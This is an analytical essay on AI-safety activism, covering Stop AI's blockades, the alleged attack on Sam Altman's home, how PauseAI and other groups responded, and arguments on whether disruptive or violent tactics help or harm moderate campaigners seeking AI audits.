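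Stop AI remains small. It joined a San Francisco protest called "Stop the AI Race" in March 2026, but only about 20 people came to City Hall when it announced Kaufmyn's sentence. Gazetteer SF reported that the group had struggled to gain support in the city despite growing public anger about data centres. Kaufmyn said the group was shifting its focus from company executives to the city's legislators, "the ones that need to stop those companies".

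In November 2025, OpenAI told headquarters staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner, a leader of Stop AI, had threatened to "murder people" at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence.

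### The attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026 someone attacked Altman's house in San Francisco with an incendiary device. No one was hurt. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of travelling there to kill Altman. They allege that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside, and police arrested him there. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) says he was carrying a document that called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors and asked others to join him.

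California charged him with eight offences, including the attempted murders of Altman and a security guard. The two federal charges, attempted destruction of property by means of explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, carry maximum sentences of 20 and 10 years. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. A judge refused bail, calling him a danger to the public while accepting that he might be seriously mentally ill.

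His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, treatment instead of prosecution, but that his lawyers weren't seeking it for now. At the same hearing, on 8 July, the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August. No court had yet decided whether he was guilty.

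Whether the attack counts as a radical flank depends partly on Moreno-Gama's motive. The federal prosecutor, Craig Missakian, said he would treat it as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy. In June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf and might have helped him (Maxwell 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). If he acted alone during a psychotic episode, he wasn't acting for a faction of any movement, although the public may still have associated him with one.

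### How campaigners and their critics responded

Safety groups condemned the attack quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), published the same day, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said that Moreno-Gama had joined its public Discord chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had held no role in the organisation and attended none of its events. PauseAI banned him after the attack.

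Stop AI said he had also joined its forum, asked "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" and stopped posting after receiving a firm yes. So both groups were enforcing their rules before the attack. His lawyer, quoted by Newsday (2026), said he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the dangers of AI. That may help his defence, but it ties him more closely to the lawful campaign.

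OpenAI said it welcomed "a good faith debate". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Altman wrote that he understood people's hostility to technology and that everyone should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". The newspaper also reported that, days earlier, someone had fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. The timing alone doesn't establish that the data centre was the motive.

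Some critics blamed people who warn of extinction. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, told Goldman that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" could radicalise anxious young people even if it didn't call for violence. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticised a senior White House official for treating talk of AI killing everyone as incitement. He also quoted a commentator who said that people promoting the idea of AI ending humanity were contributing to the violence and had to stop.

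These critics attacked a belief and the groups that campaign on it, and they did not oppose any audit or reporting law in their remarks. But a White House that treats warnings of extinction as incitement may be less willing to listen to anyone who bases a moderate proposal on the same warning.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against conflating groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring public fears could breed extremism, as he believes it did with the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the nineteenth century. Anger at AI companies extends well beyond the safety movement. Mowshowitz found people cheering the attack in Instagram comments that had nothing to do with fears of extinction.

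### Did moderates gain or lose?

The clearest harm was to PauseAI US, which is moderate in its tactics though not in its demands. Elmore was on her way to Washington to prepare a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. She had to spend much of that time answering questions about Moreno-Gama instead. Wasow found the same kind of distraction on a much larger scale in the 1960s.

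The attack doesn't seem to have hurt the groups asking Congress for smaller measures. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft bill two months after it, and Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act the month after that. In September, Sanders and Casar went further and proposed a ban on superintelligence. If the attack had made concern about AI disreputable, we would expect politicians to have avoided the subject.

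The Hugging Face break-in in July gave Congress a new reason to act, which may have hidden a small loss from the attack. The break-in is also enough to explain the renewed interest without supposing that the attack helped. The blockades appear to have mattered even less. SB 53 became law seven months after Stop AI chained OpenAI's door, and it met less opposition than SB 1047.

Polls can't measure the effect of an unexpected attack as well as they might measure that of a planned protest. Social Change Lab could survey people before Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 because it knew the protest was coming. For the attack on Altman's home, the nearest substitute would be a regular poll on AI regulation taken shortly before and after 10 April.

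The AI safety groups condemned the attack at once, and the research on distancing gives some reason to expect that this would protect moderates from harm. But that research mostly concerns blockades and damaged property. An alleged attempt to kill someone is more likely to cross the moral line that Chamberlain and Madsen's review found so important, so moderates may well be harmed anyway.

Condemning the attack also doesn't answer Weiss-Blatt's objection, which is to the belief that AI could kill everyone. A climate group can reject vandalism without discussing the climate, but an AI group that wants audits because it fears extinction can't give up that fear without losing its reason for the audits. Groups that justify audits by citing cyberattacks or fraud are less exposed to this objection, which may help them with officials who distrust talk of extinction.

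### Would a disruptive wing strengthen the moderates' position?

The argument for a disruptive wing is that it gives companies something to lose. In the privacy game by Baron and colleagues, the threat of an attack got the cooperative activists better offers. By analogy, an AI company that feared blockades might accept outside audits to win a moderate group's approval.

Blockades give an AI company a reason to accept audits only if accepting them protects it from further blockades. Stop AI wants to disband all the companies that build general-purpose AI, so it has no reason to spare one that admits auditors. A group that blockaded only companies refusing audits, and left once they agreed, would give them a reason to accept. PauseAI's campaign over Google DeepMind's promises on testing had a similarly limited aim, but used lawful tactics.

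The harm would also have to be substantial. Police cut the chain on OpenAI's door the same day, and a court order now keeps Kaufmyn away from the building. Prosecuting a few protesters costs a city much less than regulating one of its largest industries, and it doesn't require the company to concede anything.

Blockades could also make persuasion harder. Moderates such as Shlegeris depend on company researchers being willing to talk to them. Staff who have had to shelter in place because of a threat may be more suspicious of outsiders, even polite ones, who describe their work as dangerous. This is a guess about company staff, whom experiments on the general public leave out.

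After the attack on Altman's home, Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, defended nonviolent disruption by saying it was all the more important "to give people something other than violence to do". PauseAI made a similar case for lawful protest, arguing that without organised movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint.

Moreno-Gama's case doesn't clearly support either Sizemore or Weiss-Blatt. He had contact with a lawful group and a disruptive one, and neither prevented what prosecutors allege he did. Banning talk of violence protected the forums, but it may also have stopped him from discussing his ideas with people who would have argued against them. It is also impossible to tell from one case whether he became violent because of what he read there or joined because he was already desperate. Kirchner's case fits Sizemore's argument less well, because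 Kirchner had helped lead Stop AI's protests before he allegedly threatened to kill people. Neither case shows how many other people such groups have steered away from violence.

### The moral objection

Violence against people who work on AI would be wrong even if it led to an audit law. Mowshowitz says so, and explains that since almost everyone already agrees violence is immoral, campaigners often stress that it doesn't work. Some critics treat this practical argument as an admission that campaigners would use violence if it worked.

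Others claim that anyone who really expected AI to kill everyone would attack the companies, so campaigners who condemn violence must be insincere. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replied that "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." That is a practical objection to violence, and there is also a moral one, which is that being certain of a catastrophe doesn't entitle someone to kill to prevent it. Some supporters of faster AI development call anyone who delays it a murderer, because they expect AI to cure diseases. If conviction were enough to justify violence, they could justify attacking safety campaigners.

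Violence by an individual also differs from a law enforced by the state, though some critics equate the two. Legislators can debate a ban on superintelligence and later repeal it, and a company accused of breaking it could defend itself in court. An individual's attack offers no such process to the people it endangers, such as the security guard at Altman's house.

The moral objection to blockades is weaker than the objection to violence. Blockades obstruct people who have done nothing illegal, and a chained door could be dangerous in an emergency. But Stop AI's members stayed until the police came, and Kaufmyn answered for her actions at trial. Someone can agree with Elmore that campaigners shouldn't break the law and still not consider a blockade comparable to attempted murder.

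The objection also limits how moderates may use violence committed by others. A lobbyist who told a senator that an audit law would keep dangerous people quiet would be benefiting from a threat, even if someone else made it. PauseAI said that extreme events like the attack showed why a thriving pause movement was needed. Mowshowitz criticised this language because it could inflame the situation. PauseAI meant that it offers a peaceful alternative, but an official could hear the statement as a warning of what will happen if campaigners don't get their way.

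Officials also have a duty not to reject a rule because an alleged attacker shared its supporters' fears. What Moreno-Gama is accused of doing does not affect whether an audit catches dangerous faults.
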